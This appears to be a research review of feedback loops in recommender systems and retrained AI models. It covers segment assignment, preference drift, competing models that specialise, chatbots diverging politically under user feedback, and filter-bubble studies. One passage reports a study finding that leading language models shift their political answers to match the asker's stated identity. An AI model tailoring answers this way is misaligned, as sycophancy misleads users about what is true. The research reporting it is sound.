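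### What a hard assignment takes away

Consider again the user from the worked example who likes cooking more than sport. Suppose an average sport video is worth 3 minutes of this person's time and a cooking video 4 minutes, but the service starts with predictions of 5 and 2. Let *a* be 0.2 and *b* 0.8 again. Each retraining removes a fifth of both errors. After six retrainings the predictions are 3.52 minutes for sport and 3.48 for cooking. After the seventh they are 3.42 and 3.58, so cooking is ahead despite the strong feedback, which only delayed the correction.

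The proof assumes that every kind of video still appears after a new model is deployed, though how often each kind appears may change by any amount. This assumption is needed because the refit sets each prediction from the data on that kind of video. With unlimited data, it makes no difference whether cooking videos are half of what the service shows or a thousandth, but if the service shows none, there is no data to fit.

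A hard assignment, under which people in the sport segment see only sport, removes that exposure. The sport prediction falls from 5 minutes to 3, but if the service leaves its cooking prediction at 2, sport stays ahead permanently. The sport prediction is then exactly right, so the logs contain no error that would prompt anyone to reconsider the assignment. This is an inference from the assumption in the proof, since Hardt doesn't discuss user segments. It suggests that missing exposure makes a wrong assignment harder to correct than strong feedback does.

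*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves a closely related result for lenders, who learn whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. In the paper's simplest example, every applicant would repay. 90% are of one type and 10% of another, and the lender's model is so simple that it can raise the rarer type's score only by lowering the common type's. With data on everybody, retraining would treat the two types alike. But if the first model favours the rarer type even slightly, the lender accepts only that type, sees that they all repay, and retrains to the most extreme preference the model allows. From then on it rejects the other 90% of applicants, who would also have repaid.

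The mistake in this example comes entirely from what the lender doesn't observe. It isn't performative, because the applicants never respond to the model. The same gap in observation can arise when several models compete, because each learns only from the users it attracts.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the calculation and assuming the worst about them, within limits. The limits come from the idea that similar people repay at similar rates, so the outcomes of accepted applicants give some information about similar applicants who were rejected. In a simulated lending market with 400 rounds of retraining, this method came closer than any of the alternatives to the model a lender with complete data would reach. An existing method that reuses data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as training on only the latest accepted applicants.

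However, the method requires an estimate of how quickly repayment rates can change from one kind of applicant to another, and a lender can't learn this from the applicants it chose to accept. Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small set of applicants the lender had accepted at random. A video service can collect the equivalent data through exploration.

A very small amount of exploration may satisfy the theorem but be of little use in practice. Suppose the service shows 1,000 videos between retrainings to this user and others with the same tastes, and 1% of them are cooking videos. If watch times have a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the average over ten videos has a typical error of 0.95 minutes. The feedback also carries 80% of each prediction's error into the next, which raises the typical error to about 1.6 minutes in the long run, more than the one-minute difference the service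 is trying to detect. With 10% cooking videos, the long-run error falls to 0.5 minutes.

### When the taste itself moves

So far, the user's liking for cooking has stayed the same, and only the predictions have changed. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models a liking that changes too. It uses a rule called biased assimilation, under which people's preferences move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike.

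The model represents a user's taste *p* and an item *q* as arrows of length one. Their inner product, *p*·*q*, measures how much the user likes the item. After the user has seen the item, the new taste is

*p*(next) ∝ *p* + η(*p*·*q*)*q*,

where η controls how easily tastes change and the sign ∝ means that one rescales the result to length one.

Suppose the user's taste is (0.6, 0.8), where the first number is the score for sport and the second is the score for cooking, and let η be 0.1. The service shows a sport video, which is the arrow (1, 0). The user's liking for it is 0.6, so the rule adds 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 to the sport score. The taste becomes (0.66, 0.8), which is rescaled to (0.64, 0.77). After four sport videos the taste is (0.74, 0.67), and the user now prefers sport. After twenty it is (0.98, 0.19).

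If the service now re-estimates this user, it will find a strong preference for sport, even with perfect data and plenty of cooking videos in the test. The original assignment was wrong, but it has become accurate because the service changed the user's preferences. In the terms of Brown and colleagues, the user's behaviour and the model have become a stable pair, and a different pair would have formed if the service had begun with cooking.

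This also makes good engagement figures weak evidence that a service understands its users. Dean and Morgenstern show that a recommender can pick any item the user likes at all, repeat it forever, and lose only a limited total amount of enjoyment compared with a perfect recommender, because the user comes to like the item increasingly. Such a recommender learns very little about the person. If many people start with varied tastes and the service gives each of them the nearest available item, their tastes gather around those items and lose their variety. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. Segments would presumably have the same effect if each had its own narrow selection.

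A service can sometimes work out a user's original taste from their reactions. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the reactions contain enough information to distinguish the original taste from others close to it, if the recommendations covered every direction in which tastes can vary. A long run of sport videos doesn't meet that condition. To calculate the original taste, the service must also know how quickly tastes change, and Dean and Morgenstern leave noisy reactions to future work.

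A service could instead try not to move the user's taste. Dean and Morgenstern design random mixtures of items that keep it approximately where it was, provided the catalogue is varied enough and people become less impressionable over time. In the two-topic example, showing more cooking than sport because the user likes cooking more would strengthen that preference. An even split leaves the balance between the two unchanged on average, because both scores grow in the same proportion.

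Whether a lost taste can come back depends on whether we assume that something pulls people back to where they started. Dean and Morgenstern's model has no such pull, but *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) includes one. It models a person who reads news on one issue and has an opinion between −1 and +1. Each new opinion is a weighted average of the reader's original opinion, their current opinion and the position of the latest article, which is either −1 or +1.

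Suppose these weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the reader starts at −0.2. If the service shows only articles on the positive side, the opinion rises to 0.4 and stops there, because the original opinion always keeps some weight. In this model, people click more on articles they agree with, so the chance of a click on a positive article rises from 40% to 70%. The clicks therefore seem to confirm the service's choice. If the service then shows equal numbers of articles from both sides, the opinion returns to an average of −0.1, on the side where it began. The same even split would leave the converted sport fan at (0.98, 0.19).

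The two models therefore predict different results from a period of balanced exposure. If people keep an underlying taste, as in the model of Rossi and colleagues, a service could re-estimate their tastes after such a period and find something close to what they originally liked. If they don't, it would find the taste it had created, however long it waited. Both papers assume a rule for how people change and explore its consequences with mathematics and simulations, so neither can show which rule is closer to the truth.

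They do agree that randomness in the recommendations limits the damage. In simulations by Rossi and colleagues, personalised news made opinions more extreme, and readers with more extreme opinions clicked more. Adding randomness reduced both the clicks and the effect on opinions. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a learning algorithm that assumes fixed tastes while its users drift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions it learns the users' tastes despite this mistake. But the less it explores, the more likely it is to polarise them, and the service chooses how much it explores.

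## AI models that each learn from the users they attract

Competing services get no data from people who use a rival, even if they turn nobody away, much as a lender never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Music apps, search engines and chatbots retrain on what their own users do, and the retrained model then affects who uses them next. The same thing can happen inside one company that keeps a separate model for each segment, except that the company decides who gets which model.

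### How a population splits between models

Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, analyse a population of groups with different tastes. Each group divides its time among several models and, without looking ahead, shifts it towards those that make smaller errors for the group. Each model retrains, also without looking ahead, to reduce its average error on its current users.

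Under these rules, the total error never rises. This total is the sum of each model's average error for each group, weighted by the group's size and the share of its time that the model gets. It can't rise when users shift their time, because the models stay fixed and no group's average error increases. Nor can it rise when the models retrain, because the users stay put and no model's average error increases. A single group's error can still go up for a while if the model it uses retrains to suit others.

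A division is stable if every group uses exactly one model and strictly prefers it to the others as they currently are. A group that splits its time between models almost never stays split. If it uses one model slightly more, that model gets better at serving it and attracts the rest of its use. A split can last only if the models are equally good for the group and none could serve it better, and the slightest change in tastes would end it. In a simulation with Californian census data, six racial groups began by dividing their time almost equally among three models that predicted commuting times, and every group ended up using a single model.

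Dean and colleagues point out that this process resembles k-means clustering, a common method of sorting data into groups. K-means assigns each data point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Both k-means and a market of models that learn from their own users can get stuck on a poor grouping.

Suppose three groups of users want a service set to 0, 1 and 5 on some scale, and make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the population. A model's error for each group is its squared distance from what the group wants. (This is a variation on an example by Dean and colleagues.) With two models, the best division puts the first two groups together at 0.5 and gives the third its own model at 5, for a total error of 0.225. But if the groups at 1 and 5 start out sharing a model, it settles at 1.73, while the other model settles at 0. The group at 1 stays because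 its own model is 0.73 away and the other is 1 away. The total error is then 1.31, nearly six times the minimum.

If the whole group at 1 moved, the models would soon adjust to 0.5 and 5, and the group would be better off. But its members compare the models as they are now, and the other one is worse for them. The division is a bad one even though everyone has chosen freely and both models fit their data as well as they can.

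### Why specialisation can serve users well

With only one model, groups it serves badly use it less, so it gets less data from them and serves them even worse. With several models, those groups can switch to another, which then adapts to them. Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups and repeatedly split one model into two. Total error fell as the number of models grew, although some groups ended up worse off.

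Su and Dean (2024), in *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose*, compared services that learn only from their own users with services that share all their data. They varied how often simulated users picked the best service rather than a random one. When users chose well, overall error was lower if services learned only from their own users, even though each service had less data. When users mostly chose at random, sharing data worked better.

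At predicting whether people in Alabama had jobs, the specialised models were more accurate than shared ones for the people who chose them but less accurate for the population as a whole. Their accuracy for the whole population sometimes declined as training went on. Specialisation therefore helps people who find the right model but leaves anyone who gets the wrong one worse off.

Users' goals also matter. People choosing a lender want approval, whether or not they can repay. Shekhtman and Dean (2024), in *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*, show that lenders who retrain their models only on current applicants can get stuck in a repeating cycle. Once bad risks leave, the lender's data no longer include them, so the new model may approve them again and they return. If lenders also keep data on past applicants, the process stabilises under certain conditions, including that some model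 could classify everyone correctly.

In the lending model, whether someone can repay doesn't depend on the lender's prediction, so old records remain valid. Old watch times, however, were influenced by old predictions, which may explain why the lending result seems to conflict with Hardt's finding that pooling old logs can slow the correction of an early error.

### The overspecialisation trap

People don't always choose the platform that suits them best. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) model this in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* by giving each user a fixed favourite platform. The user goes to this favourite out of habit with probability τ, and otherwise goes to the platform whose model currently makes the smallest error for them.

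Their main negative result applies when τ is at least one half. For any low error ε and any higher error Γ, there is a market in which a single model could serve the whole population with an error of at most ε, but ordinary retraining leads at least one of the competing models to an error of Γ or more on that population. The theorem does not show how common such markets are.

The proof uses two groups and models that consist of a single slope. For group A, which might be 1% of the population, the correct slope is 9. For group B, the other 99%, it is −1. A model's average error for a group is the squared difference between its slope and the correct one. The best slope for the whole population is −0.9, with an average error of 0.99. The platform that group A favours instead ends up with a slope of 9, which is perfect for group A but has an average error of 99 over the whole population.

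To see why retraining ends there, consider the users who are shopping for quality and where else they could go:

- **All of them use model A.** Model B is then left with only the loyal members of group B. Retraining fits it to them perfectly, so group B's shoppers leave model A for model B. The same argument rules out everyone shopping at model B.
- **The two groups' shoppers swap platforms.** If more than half of each group acts out of habit, model B still gets relatively more data from group B than model A does. It is therefore the better model for group B, and the shoppers swap back. (At exactly one half, the two models would be identical and the comparison would end in a tie.)

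The only possibility left is that each group's shoppers use the same platform as its loyal members. Each model then has data only from the group that favours it. When τ is below one half, several outcomes are possible, depending on where the models start, but Narang and colleagues found similar gaps in simulations with τ at 0.3.

Whether this is a trap depends on whose error counts. In the two-group example, every user ends up with a model that fits them perfectly. The outcome is bad for a platform that wants to attract new kinds of users, and for anyone who ends up with the wrong model. A member of group B who got model A would face an average error of 100 instead of zero. Someone a service has put in the wrong segment may be in this position.

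### Asking other models about missing users

Narang and colleagues propose probing, in which a platform queries its rivals' models to learn about people who don't use it. The platform takes descriptions of users from the whole population, collects other models' predictions for them, and trains on these predictions alongside its own data. A weight *p* controls how much the predictions count. Developers of language models already do something similar. Stanford, for example, trained its Alpaca model on the output of an OpenAI model.

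The method works only if the borrowed answers are good. If most rivals do well on the whole population, the platform can query all of them and take the median. If there is a known market leader, it can query that one. If every rival is a narrow specialist, it can still send each query to the platform which that kind of user favours. With enough queries, the platform's error on the whole population is then at most a constant multiple of

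(1 + 1/*p*) × ε + *B*,

where ε is the lowest error any single model could achieve and *B* is the average squared error of the borrowed answers.

The experiments used three sets of real data with simulated competition:

| Data | Competing models | Result of probing |
|---|---|---|
| Census: employment in Alabama | 5 | Accuracy rose from about 60% to 78%, one point below a model trained on everyone |
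| MovieLens: film ratings | 5 | Squared error fell from about 6.2 to 3.5 |
| Amazon: positive or negative reviews | 9, one per product category | Helped, even when some queries went to a random rival |

The first two results are for a single probing model, with τ set to 0.7. Few queries were necessary, with accuracy on the census data at about 68% after five queries and 78% after fifty. Narang and colleagues assigned users their favourite platforms by clustering or by product category, so the experiments don't show how strongly users favour particular platforms in real markets. The probing platform queried its rivals only once, at the start. If all platforms kept querying each other while they learned, the process might become unstable.

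Probing can also hurt loyal users. In the two-group example, if model A probes with *p* = 0.5 and gets perfect answers, its slope moves from 9 to −0.71 and its error on the whole population falls from 99 to about 1. But its error for group A rises from zero to 94, and switching would not help them, since model B's error for them is 100. Before probing, each group had a model that suited it. The conflict arises because each model has only one slope for all users, and a more flexible model that could tell the groups apart might avoid it. Narang and colleagues note that a platform that cares mainly about its existing users may prefer a small *p*.

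### When the service makes the choice

In all of these models, at least some users leave when they get poor predictions. Someone whom a service has assigned to a segment usually can't leave and may not know that other models exist. In the rule above, this means that τ is 1 and the service has picked the person's favourite platform. Each segment's model becomes the best fit to whoever the service put there.

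The service could itself move each person to the segment whose model makes the smallest error for them. This would correspond to the assignment step in k-means, and the argument that total error never rises would also apply, provided the service could measure everyone's error under every model.

Re-assigning users is harder than re-assigning data points in k-means. K-means compares a fixed data point with each centre, but the sport model helped produce the record of a viewer in the sport segment. Comparing that record with each model therefore favours the current assignment, even if it is wrong. People who have tried two services can compare them, but an assigned user's log usually covers only one.

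One advantage of assignment is that a company running all the segments holds all their data and can share it among them without querying a competitor.

### Chatbots with different political audiences

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, ask whether competing chatbots could drift apart politically. People with different politics might choose different chatbots. If developers then refined each chatbot on feedback from its own users, the chatbots would become more different, which could sort users more strongly by politics. Törnberg and colleagues call this loop the centrifugal alignment spiral.

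The first step relies on an earlier experiment by most of the same researchers, in which 1,884 Americans judged the output of four AI systems and then chose one for a task that rewarded accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in the later, rewarded task. In 71% of cases, people went back to a model they had previously preferred.

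To test the second step, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on feedback from different simulated audiences:

1. They selected 500 questions from American opinion surveys on which the parties differed most, and had the model write eight candidate answers to each.
2. Simulated users picked the best and worst answers. One copy of the model had an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other had the reverse.
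3. They trained each copy to make the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.
4. They gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties also differed strongly, without mentioning the politics of the person asking.

| Model | New questions on which the copies disagreed | Same, after weaker training | Effect on topics left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% | Clear divergence along party lines |
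| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% | Mainly on economic policy and welfare |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Not tested | Direction varied with topic and wording |

The main results are averages over five complete training runs. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because two copies can come to disagree even when they train on the same kind of audience, and the main experiment had no such pair for comparison. The better evidence is that in every run, for all three models, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats.

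In a smaller experiment, Törnberg and colleagues tested pooled feedback by replacing a growing share of each copy's audience with simulated users drawn from the whole survey population. Disagreement fell from 31.9% with no replacement to 21.3% when 25% of the audience was replaced, 16.9% at 50%, 10.0% at 75% and 3.8% at 100%. At 100%, both copies had the same kind of audience and differed only in the random draws, so 3.8% gives a rough idea of how much disagreement chance produces. The experiment used a very small Qwen model and only one run at each level.

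These audiences were much more one-sided than the human experiment suggests. If two chatbots shared the market and the gap in choices between the parties were 20 points, each would have an audience split about 60 to 40. The version with 75% pooling comes closest to this split, and its copies disagreed on 10% of questions. The simulated users were also more uniform than real ones, because each preferred the answer with the most support in their party. If 55% of Democrats supported one answer and 45% another, every simulated Democrat preferred the first. Törnberg and colleagues describe the design as a stress test and don't offer it as an estimate of what is happening now.

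### A simulated market of four models

To see what happens when both steps repeat, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds. The users have fixed political positions between −1 and 1, in two equal groups centred on −0.4 and 0.4. The models start close to zero, with small random differences. In each round, every user chooses a model and is more likely to pick one with a similar position. Each model then moves towards the average feedback from its users:

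next position = position + η × (average feedback − position) − λ × position.

Here η is the strength of the response to feedback, and λ is a pull back towards neutral. In the main runs, η was 0.05 and λ was 0.01. A third setting, the users' sensitivity to political fit, was 4.

The models moved apart and their audiences became more separate. Across the simulations, the models' random starting positions and their final positions had a correlation of 0.974, so a model that began slightly to the left almost always ended up on the left. This correlation doesn't measure how far the models diverged, since models that never moved would have a correlation of 1.

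A rough calculation from these equations shows when small differences grow. While the models are close together, one that stands a distance *d* to the right of their average attracts users whose average position is about 0.41 × sensitivity × *d*, where 0.41 is the typical user's distance from the centre. Each round therefore multiplies *d* by about

1 + η × (0.41 × sensitivity − 1) − λ.

With the settings above, this is 1.02, so differences grow by about 2% a round at first. They would shrink if the sensitivity were below about 2.9. The human experiment can't show whether real users' sensitivity is above or below that value, because the 20-point gap implies a sensitivity of about 4 if people see only small political differences between the models, and about 2 if they see differences twice as large.

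When Törnberg and colleagues gave users a habit of returning to their previous model, set to match the 71% repeat rate, the models diverged more. By the same rough calculation, this habit multiplies the effect of political fit by about 1.6 once audiences have settled, which lowers the threshold for divergence from 2.9 to about 1.8. Models in a market with a sensitivity of 2 would then diverge, whereas without habit their differences would fade. But people may also return to a model because they like its politics, in which case adding habit to political fit counts that preference twice.

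The models can diverge only so far, because the users' views never change in this simulation. A model whose users average 0.4 settles at about 0.33.

### Do people sort by what the training changes?

The main gap in the evidence is that Törnberg and colleagues didn't ask people to choose between the trained models. The human experiment shows that people's politics predict which existing chatbots they choose, but not that people would notice the differences that feedback produced, or act on them. Törnberg and colleagues suggest a blind test in which people choose between the two trained copies.

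People may not choose chatbots mainly for the content of their answers. A large study of how Americans perceive political bias in AI, summarised in *AI's Political Architecture*, covered the major models released by late summer 2025. People judged Grok's answers to contentious political questions to be the most left-wing, yet Republicans were the ones more likely to choose it. Brand reputation could explain this. If so, retraining might shift a chatbot's answers without changing its audience, and the feedback loop between the two would be incomplete.

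People tend to choose chatbots that share their politics when the political lean is obvious. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, offered participants a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot for checking news headlines. Of the liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Correct fact checks generally moved people's trust in the right direction even when the chatbot's politics didn't match theirs, so the choice made less difference than one might expect.

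It is also unclear how much real developers let each model's own users shape its training. They can filter, balance or pool feedback before training, and they publish little about how they do this.

### Breaking the loop without moving anyone

Two further checks in the simulation separate the sorting of users from its effect on training. In one, users chose models as usual, but the simulation shuffled their feedback among the models before each update. In the other, every model received the average feedback of the whole population. Both changes largely removed the divergence.

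This happens because, in the update equation, shuffled or pooled feedback sets each model's target close to the population average, whoever its users are. The differences between models then shrink by about 6% a round, so any initial difference halves in about 11 rounds. Users can still sort by the remaining differences, but their sorting no longer affects what each model learns.

A company could leave users in their current segments and train each segment's model partly on data from the others. This would keep the models from growing further apart and reduce the harm from a wrong assignment, because the wrong model would be less extreme. But it wouldn't identify the people in the wrong segment or supply evidence about content that nobody in any segment had seen.

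Pooling also gives up some of the benefits of specialisation that Su and Dean measured. In the simulated market, the pooled target is close to zero, where there are few users. Partial pooling is a possible compromise, since replacing a quarter of the feedback removed a third of the disagreement in the small experiment. Competing companies would have to cooperate to pool feedback, and someone would have to decide whose preferences count towards the common target.

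Pooling users' feedback can keep separate models from drifting apart, but a single model trained on everyone can still give different answers to people with different politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that six leading models changed their political answers according to the asker's stated identity. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues also trained models on a balanced mixture of feedback that named each user's party. In a single run, Mistral then gave self-declared Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3–4%.

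## Film viewers, shoppers and news readers followed over months

Records of real users can show whether people's choices narrow in practice, whereas simulated users change only as their designers decide. These records suggest that many people's choices do narrow, usually by a small amount, and that recommendations are not clearly the main cause. On a film site, choices narrowed less among people who followed recommendations than among people who ignored them. In an online shop, the range of products offered narrowed slightly more for people who followed recommendations. Randomised experiments, which give firmer evidence about causes, show that recommendations change what people pick within minutes, but have so far found only small changes in what people think.

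### Three ways to measure narrowing

The most direct measure is the variety in what one user consumes. Researchers count the categories a person sees, average the distance between all pairs of items in a list, or calculate a Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is zero when a person's consumption is spread evenly over the items they use, and approaches one when nearly all of it goes to a single item out of many.

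A recommender can widen the variety each user sees while making users more alike. Suppose one viewer watches only sport and another only cooking, and a recommender leads both to watch half of each. Each viewer now watches two genres instead of one, but their mix of genres is identical. Researchers often measure similarity between users by the share of items they have in common.

The third measure is how tightly users cluster, or how close they are to the centre of their own group compared with the distance between groups. It is the most relevant to segments, but it is a poor measure of how varied one person's choices are, because researchers usually place each user at the average of the items they clicked on. Someone who alternates between horror films and comedies can have the same average as someone who watches only horror comedies.

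### Followers and ignorers

MovieLens is a website where people rate films and receive recommendations. *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014) used the site's long-term records to examine whether recommendations narrow what people watch. Its first author describes the method separately (Nguyen, 2014). The researchers dropped each person's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had suggested those films to learn the person's tastes. They also dropped ratings from the next three months, when people may still be rating films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and compared the first block with the last, using a database that describes films by their content.

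The films that MovieLens recommended became slightly more alike over time, and so did the films people rated. But people who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks narrowed less than people who never took any. Nguyen concludes that narrowing is the natural result of developing preferences and that recommendations can slow it down.

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) uses a simulation that offers an explanation for this pattern. Each simulated user consumes increasingly similar items over time, even without recommendations. Recommendations widen the range of items each user consumes but make users more like each other. In the simulation, ordinary changes in taste over time could produce the MovieLens result. The simulation can't show that this happened, because MovieLens users decided for themselves whether to follow the suggestions. Someone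 with broad interests may find more of the suggested films worth watching.

Shoppers on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, seemed to show the opposite pattern. In *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2020) collected five months of logs from 86,192 users and analysed the last three. They measured the share of recommendation pages on which each person clicked at least once. They called the 6,183 people who clicked on at least 80% of their pages "followers" and the 6,979 who clicked on at most 20% "ignorers". They then compared each group's first and last blocks of activity, with each block made up of 200 recommended items, 100 clicks or ten purchases.

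| Measure | Followers | Ignorers |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of recommended items, first and last block | 1.0945, then 1.0882 | 1.0992, then 1.0989 |
| Fall in cluster tightness, clicks | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Fall in cluster tightness, purchases | 33.3 | 37.3 |
| Match between first and last clusters, clicks | 0.099 | 0.077 |
| Match between first and last clusters, purchases | 0.065 | 0.064 |

Variety, measured as the average distance between recommended items, fell by 0.6% for followers and by almost nothing for ignorers. The p-values for most of these comparisons are tiny, but they come from 50 overlapping samples of the same users, so they overstate how certain the results are. Even if the fall is real, 0.6% in three months is very small.

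Ge and colleagues measured cluster tightness by sorting users into clusters based on their first block and checking how well the same clusters fitted the last block. The fit worsened in both groups, as one would expect when sales campaigns and new products change what people look at. It worsened less among followers, which Ge and colleagues took as a sign that recommendations had reinforced followers' interests.

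That conclusion depends on the number of clusters. Ge and colleagues averaged the click results over the ranges that best suited each group, 19 to 29 clusters for followers and 15 to 25 for ignorers. The measured fall is larger with fewer clusters, which raises the average for ignorers. At every number from 19 to 25, where the ranges overlap, the followers' clusters loosened more than the ignorers' did. With 24 clusters, for example, the fall was 48.2 for followers and 45.7 for ignorers.

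The last measure in the table is more robust. Ge and colleagues sorted users into clusters again at the end and compared the new grouping with the old one, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. When users were clustered by clicks, the two groupings matched better for followers, and the gap is wider when both groups of users have the same number of clusters (0.097 against 0.069 with 24 clusters). Purchases showed no detectable difference, perhaps because prices and incomes limit what people can buy whatever they are shown.

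For a service that sorts people into segments, how low all these matches are may matter more than the gap between the groups. After three months, the clusters resembled the original ones only slightly more than chance would produce. Some of the change must be noise, because each user's position averages only 100 clicks or ten purchases, and clustering algorithms divide users near a boundary somewhat arbitrarily. The figures are a reason not to treat a segment based on 100 clicks as permanent, but regrouping everyone every three months would move many people whose tastes hadn't changed.

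The Taobao and MovieLens results conflict less directly than they seem to. On MovieLens, followers' own consumption narrowed less. On Taobao, the variety measure covers what the shop showed people, and Ge and colleagues didn't report it for what people clicked on or bought. They suggest that film advertising concentrates on big commercial releases, which leaves a recommender room to introduce people to less familiar films.

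Self-selection could bias the results of both studies in either direction. People with stable tastes are easier to predict, so they get better recommendations and click on more of them. Followers would then have more stable interests even if the recommendations had no influence on them. The groups also differed from the start, as followers on Taobao already saw slightly less varied items in the first block. Comparing changes instead of levels corrects for this only if both groups' tastes would otherwise have changed in the same way. Both studies also classified people by their behaviour over the whole period, so someone whose interests gradually shrank to what the service offered would count as a follower partly because of that change.

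### A year of short videos

Short-video apps leave users less room to ignore recommendations, because almost everything arrives through a single feed. In *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024) followed 400,000 users of a leading Chinese app for a year from the day they registered. The data cover 400 million views of 20 million videos. Each video has a category at three levels, which might be sport, then football, then a particular team. The top level has 58 categories, the second 326 and the third 512.

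The main measure was coverage, the share of all categories that a person saw in a week. Coverage fell at the top level towards the end of the year. It rose at the second level, which partly offset the fall, and stayed mostly flat at the third. The average user therefore ended the year watching fewer broad topics but a wider mix within them. A person can be locked into sport and still see many kinds of sport, so a service that checks variety at only one level could miss either the narrowing or the widening.

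Sukiennik and colleagues also report that the proportion of users in a filter bubble stayed roughly constant, but this result follows largely from their definition. They counted a user as in a bubble if the user saw fewer categories than the median user that week. The proportion therefore can never exceed half, and it stays near half whether everybody starts seeing fewer categories or more. The coverage figures are more informative because they don't compare users with each other.

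Coverage has its own weakness because it depends on how much people watch. The dataset averages about 19 views per user per week. Someone who picked evenly at random among all 58 top-level topics would see about 16 of them in 19 videos, but only about 13 in 14 videos. A fall in viewing towards the end of the year could therefore look like a narrowing of taste. A fairer comparison would use the same number of videos for each person and week, similar to the fixed-size blocks in the MovieLens and Taobao studies.

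The study also has no comparison group that used the app without recommendations. The data leave out videos that people skipped immediately, so a topic could disappear from someone's record either because the app stopped offering it or because the person kept swiping past it. Sukiennik and colleagues suggest that once an app understands someone's main interests, variety within those interests matters more than variety across topics. Their suggestion assumes that the app is learning people's real interests, which it would not be doing if it had assigned them to the wrong segment.

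### Experiments that change the recommendations

Random assignment removes self-selection because chance decides who gets which recommendations. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans in total, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage.

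In the first three experiments, people watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For a random half of participants, three of the four recommendations took the same political side as the video they had just watched. For the rest, two took each side. Liberals and conservatives always began with a video from their own side, while moderates began with a random one. Sessions averaged 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again immediately afterwards.

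The recommendations changed what people watched. With the slanted system, the share of liberal videos was 6 percentage points higher among liberals' choices and 12 points lower among conservatives' choices. This is about what the change in supply would produce by itself. Someone who picks at random from the slanted lists has a 75% chance of choosing their own side at the first choice. That chance falls to 62.5% at the second, because some people have already crossed over and now get lists that favour the other side, and then to 56% and 53%. The average over four choices is 62%, compared with 50% for the balanced lists. People in every group also mildly preferred their own side, choosing it 4 to 5 points more often than random picking would.

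The slanted system hardly changed opinions, which Liu and colleagues scored from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The experiments could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04, and almost all the estimated effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, where conservatives ended up 0.03 more conservative than with balanced recommendations, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative.

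The opening video had more influence. Among moderates, starting with a liberal rather than a conservative video made a difference to opinions two or three times as large as the smallest effect of the slanted system that each experiment could reliably detect. The opening video also affected which recommendations came next, so the difference isn't purely the effect of one video. Still, it suggests that what a system shows someone first, which an initial segment assignment determines, can matter more than a moderate slant afterwards.

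Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, ran an experiment that comes even closer to serving people by segment. They used participants' own answers to sort 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States into four groups: left, centre, right and not interested in politics. One news recommender offered articles about migration that other members of the person's group had liked in an earlier survey. A second drew half its suggestions from the person's own group and half from the other groups. Both took account of what the person had just read. A control version picked articles at random.

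The one-sided recommender made people's views on migration somewhat more extreme. Based on the published coefficients, the effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation in both countries for someone at the political centre, and it shrank towards zero for people with stronger politics. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that only moderates were affected. But the difference between moderates and others wasn't statistically significant, so the evidence that moderates were affected is stronger than the evidence that others weren't. The one-sided recommender had no detectable effect on how much people disliked opposing parties. In Germany, the balanced recommender reduced this dislike among moderates, but not among people with extreme views.

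Left-leaning Germans read an average of 2.84 articles that their own group had liked under the one-sided recommender and 2.82 under the balanced one, compared with 1.22 when the articles were random. The balanced recommender offered them more variety, but they didn't choose it. Only right-leaning readers read clearly fewer of their own group's favourites under the balanced recommender. In the United States, their average fell from 4.84 to 2.04. If a service explores users' interests by mixing in a few unfamiliar items, the results may therefore mainly show that people pass them over when something familiar is next to them.

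### From one session to many months

These experiments can show that a change in recommendations caused a change in choices or opinions. They can also rule out large immediate effects, at least for the topics and people they covered. A 23-minute session is quite long for the field. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the same journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds.

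Neither experiment can show what repeated sessions would do. Suppose each session moves someone's opinion by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too little for the YouTube experiments to detect reliably. If none of this change fades, 50 sessions will move the opinion by 0.5. If a fifth of the accumulated change fades before each new session, the total will level off at about 0.05. A single session looks the same in both cases. The first case corresponds to Dean and Morgenstern's model, in which nothing pulls people back, and the second to the model of Rossi and colleagues, in which something does.

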